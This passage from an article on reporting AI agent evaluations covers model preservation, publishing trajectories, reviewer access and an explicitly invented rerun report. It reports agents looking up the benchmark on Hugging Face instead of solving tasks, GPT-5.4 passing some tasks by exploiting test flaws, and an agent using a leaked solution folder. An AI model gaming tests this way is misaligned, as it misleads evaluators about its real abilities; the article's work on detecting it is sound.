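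Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so these models are a safer choice for studies that others may want to repeat. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a closed model, researchers can no longer use it in comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available to the public again. OpenAI may let some developers pay for continued access. The European Open Source AI Index points out that keeping old models available for research conflicts with their makers' business interests.

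### Publishing trajectories without spoiling the test

Published trajectories let outsiders find faults that the evaluator missed, as Liu did with HAL's trajectories. But a successful trajectory usually contains a solution to the task, so publishing it can create a new leak. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

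Trajectories can also contain passwords or personal data. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises users to remove these before publishing traces, and to keep the files private if they aren't sure what is inside. But removing information can make a replay impossible. For instance, if the evaluator blanks out a booking number, the recorded command to change that booking will fail.

A reasonable compromise is to publish everything that doesn't reveal answers and give independent reviewers access to the rest. The public part can include the result of every attempt at every task, the number of errors and exclusions, the limits, the digests and the grader version. With these, anyone can recalculate the score, compare two agents task by task and see whether the evaluator reran only failures. The evaluator can release the full trajectories once the tasks are no longer in use.

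Kirgis and colleagues also recommend restricted access for independent evaluators. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have had access to its models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5. Close reading can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Readers who can't see the trajectories have to trust the reviewers' judgement, so the report should state how many successes the reviewers rejected and why.

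### A model report of a clean rerun

The following report is invented. The evaluator rebuilt every environment image to remove a leaked answer and included some unaffected tasks to check whether rebuilding had changed anything else. The margins are slightly too wide because they ignore differences in difficulty between tasks.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Fault | In 24 of 200 tasks, the environment contained a folder with the reference solution's output. |
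| Evidence for the fault | In the original run, the agent opened the folder in 13 of the 24 tasks and passed all 13. |
| The one change | The evaluator deleted the folder and rebuilt all images with the same package versions. The instructions and grader are unchanged. The digests of the old and new images are public. |
| Agent and limits | Model A, version of 3 March 2026, with default settings and version 2.4.1 of the scaffold. Each attempt had 8 GB of memory, two hours and no internet access, which the evaluator confirmed from inside the environment. |
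| Tasks run again | All 24 affected tasks, whether the agent had passed or failed them, and 24 of the other 176, drawn at random. |
| Runs per condition | Ten attempts at each task with the old image and ten with the new one, in random order, on 10–12 November 2026. This makes 960 attempts. The evaluator published the plan on 9 November. |
| Errors and exclusions | Seven further attempts crashed before the agent's first action, and the evaluator replaced them under a rule in the plan. The 31 attempts that ran out of time count as failures. The grader ran on all 960. |
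| Affected tasks | The agent passed 192 of 240 attempts with the folder (80%) and 132 of 240 without it (55%). The difference is 25 points, with a 95% margin of 8. |
| Unaffected tasks | The agent passed 149 of 240 attempts with the old images (62%) and 146 of 240 with the new ones (61%). The difference is 1 point, with a margin of 9, so only a large side effect of rebuilding is ruled out. |
| Records | The result of every attempt is public. Independent reviewers can read the trajectories, which contain solutions. |
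| Claim | The folder raised this agent's average score on the 200 tasks by about 3 points (24/200 × 25), with a margin of 1. No other agent has taken the corrected test, so the result doesn't support a ranking. |
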